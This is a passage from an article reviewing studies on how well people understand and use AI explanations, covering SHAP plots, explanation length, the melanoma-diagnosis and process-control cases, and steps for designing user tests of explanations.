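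Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Only four raised any doubt about the ages. One participant noticed the spike and couldn't explain it, but still decided that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Among other things, they asked what the score axis of each plot represented.

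| Plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature across cases | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

This was a strict test, because someone can read a ranking off a chart without being able to define its units. But many of the wrong answers were serious mistakes. People often took the scores to be the model's predictions or the true labels.

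About half the participants saw plots with rearranged labels, which made the least important features look like the most important. The rearranged labels lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds favoured deploying it. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less keen to deploy the model.

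Participants read the transparent model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots and with less mental effort. But the overconfidence occurred with both, so transparency alone doesn't prevent it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what data-protection law requires of explanations, some experts in other fields also found SHAP's charts confusing or possibly misleading.

### Are shorter explanations better?

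Two controlled experiments summarised by Kaur and colleagues give some support to the advice to show lay readers only a few reasons. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few features, but were no more or less willing to follow it. Seeing the workings could make people follow the model when it made a mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Lage and colleagues varied the length and complexity of explanations constructed for the experiment, and found that longer ones overloaded readers.

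*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 participants by Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations from language models increased participants' confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

These results suggest that longer explanations take more effort to read and can create unjustified confidence, which is a good reason to include only additions that help the reader. They don't show that cutting a particular chart from eight bars to three would improve decisions. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers found SHAP charts easier to understand with added text that related the scores to their own situation, while experts preferred brief interpretations. The study had only seven participants, who rated their own understanding, but it suggests that a short list of reasons may still need a few sentences of explanation.

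### When explanations improved decisions

Most of the benefit of an explained prediction seems to come from the prediction itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies with 4,589 participants. People did better with explained AI support than with no AI support, but the explanations added little to the effect of the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average gain may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

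*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more encouraging results. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles with a classifier's help. Its explanations marked a region of the image and described it in terms dermatologists use. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

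The dermatologists always saw the predictions alone first and then the same images with explanations, so a second look may have helped. The gain was not significant in the subgroup of 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracker. Some of the improvement may also have come from following the classifier more often, since it was more accurate than they were. In the cases analysed for eye movements, their agreement with it rose from 644 to 658 out of 753. The researchers had also trained the classifier to recognise features that dermatologists had marked, so the explanations were not purely post-hoc.

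An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised trust by about 17.5%, but it didn't find a significant gain in accuracy over plain predictions. Trust was also the same whether the classifier displayed high or low certainty, which suggests that dermatologists may have trouble catching its errors. Chanda and colleagues suggest that their later trial may have done better because it used a more accurate classifier, gave the dermatologists no extra rating tasks, and showed only the explanation the classifier was most confident about instead of all of them. Because the trial made all these changes at once, it can't show which one mattered.

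How much an explanation helps probably depends on what its reader already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can judge the tone of a text for themselves, and the explanations gave them little new information. Detecting deception is much harder. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time. But improvement on this task doesn't necessarily mean that people understood anything, since someone who does little better than chance will improve just by following a more accurate model.

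People can also give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a method that combined independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. With the dermatologists from the 2024 study, the method gained 3 percentage points, while advice with explanations was no better than advice alone. An organisation deciding whether to pay for explanations should test this alternative too.

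### Fitting the display to its user

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, explained recommendations for a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. Their software calculated how much each input had contributed to a change in the recommended pressure and speed, and a language model turned the scores into text. Three experts who read the results consistently skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation. They preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar" and percentages of the maximum speed to raw units. One expert, who had no background in SHAP, couldn't follow the section on what the values meant.

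The team put a one-sentence summary first and removed the raw scores, but kept the main reasons. In one example, a coarser product target lowered the recommended pressure by about 3.5 bar and coarser ore raised it by about 0.5 bar, for a net change of −3 bar. An operator can check that sum and judge whether the reasons fit conditions at the plant. The full scores are still worth storing for engineers investigating a bad recommendation.

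The experts called the explanations helpful, but their feedback was gathered informally, without a control group. Nobody measured whether operators would make better decisions with the explanations or reject a faulty recommendation. Darm and colleagues plan a formal study.

### Designing a user test

1. Start with the decision. Recruit people who make it at work, and use real cases with known answers. Lenders have a particular problem here, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can use past loans, but the results may not apply to refused applicants.
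2. Compare at least three conditions: no model, the model's output alone, and the output with an explanation. Without the middle one, an improvement due to the prediction looks like an improvement due to the explanation. A fourth condition with deliberately wrong explanations, like the rearranged plots, shows whether readers respond to the content or just to the presence of a chart.
3. Assign people or cases to conditions at random. If everyone uses several conditions, vary the order and don't repeat cases.
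4. Include enough cases where the model is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 40 random cases will contain about two errors. Choose more, including errors from any known shortcut, and report how often people follow the model separately for right and wrong outputs. Then weight the results by the model's real error rate to estimate overall accuracy in use.
5. Measure accuracy apart from confidence. Ask for the decision first and then for the chance that it is correct. Someone who averages 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 10 points. Check too whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.
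6. Test understanding with questions that have definite answers, such as "Would the model still refuse this applicant if they had low debt?" Try these on a few people beforehand, and ask them to describe the axes in their own words, so that a badly labelled chart doesn't spoil the main test.
7. Work out the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

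   7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

   independent decisions. For a rise from 80% to 83%, that is about 2,600. The fraud study had about 415 reviews per condition on average. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, which usually raises the number needed when different people see different conditions, while having each person use every condition can lower it.
8. Decide in advance which results would justify showing the explanation. If it raises confidence but not accuracy, and people reject fewer of the model's errors, leave it out of the decision screen even if they like it.
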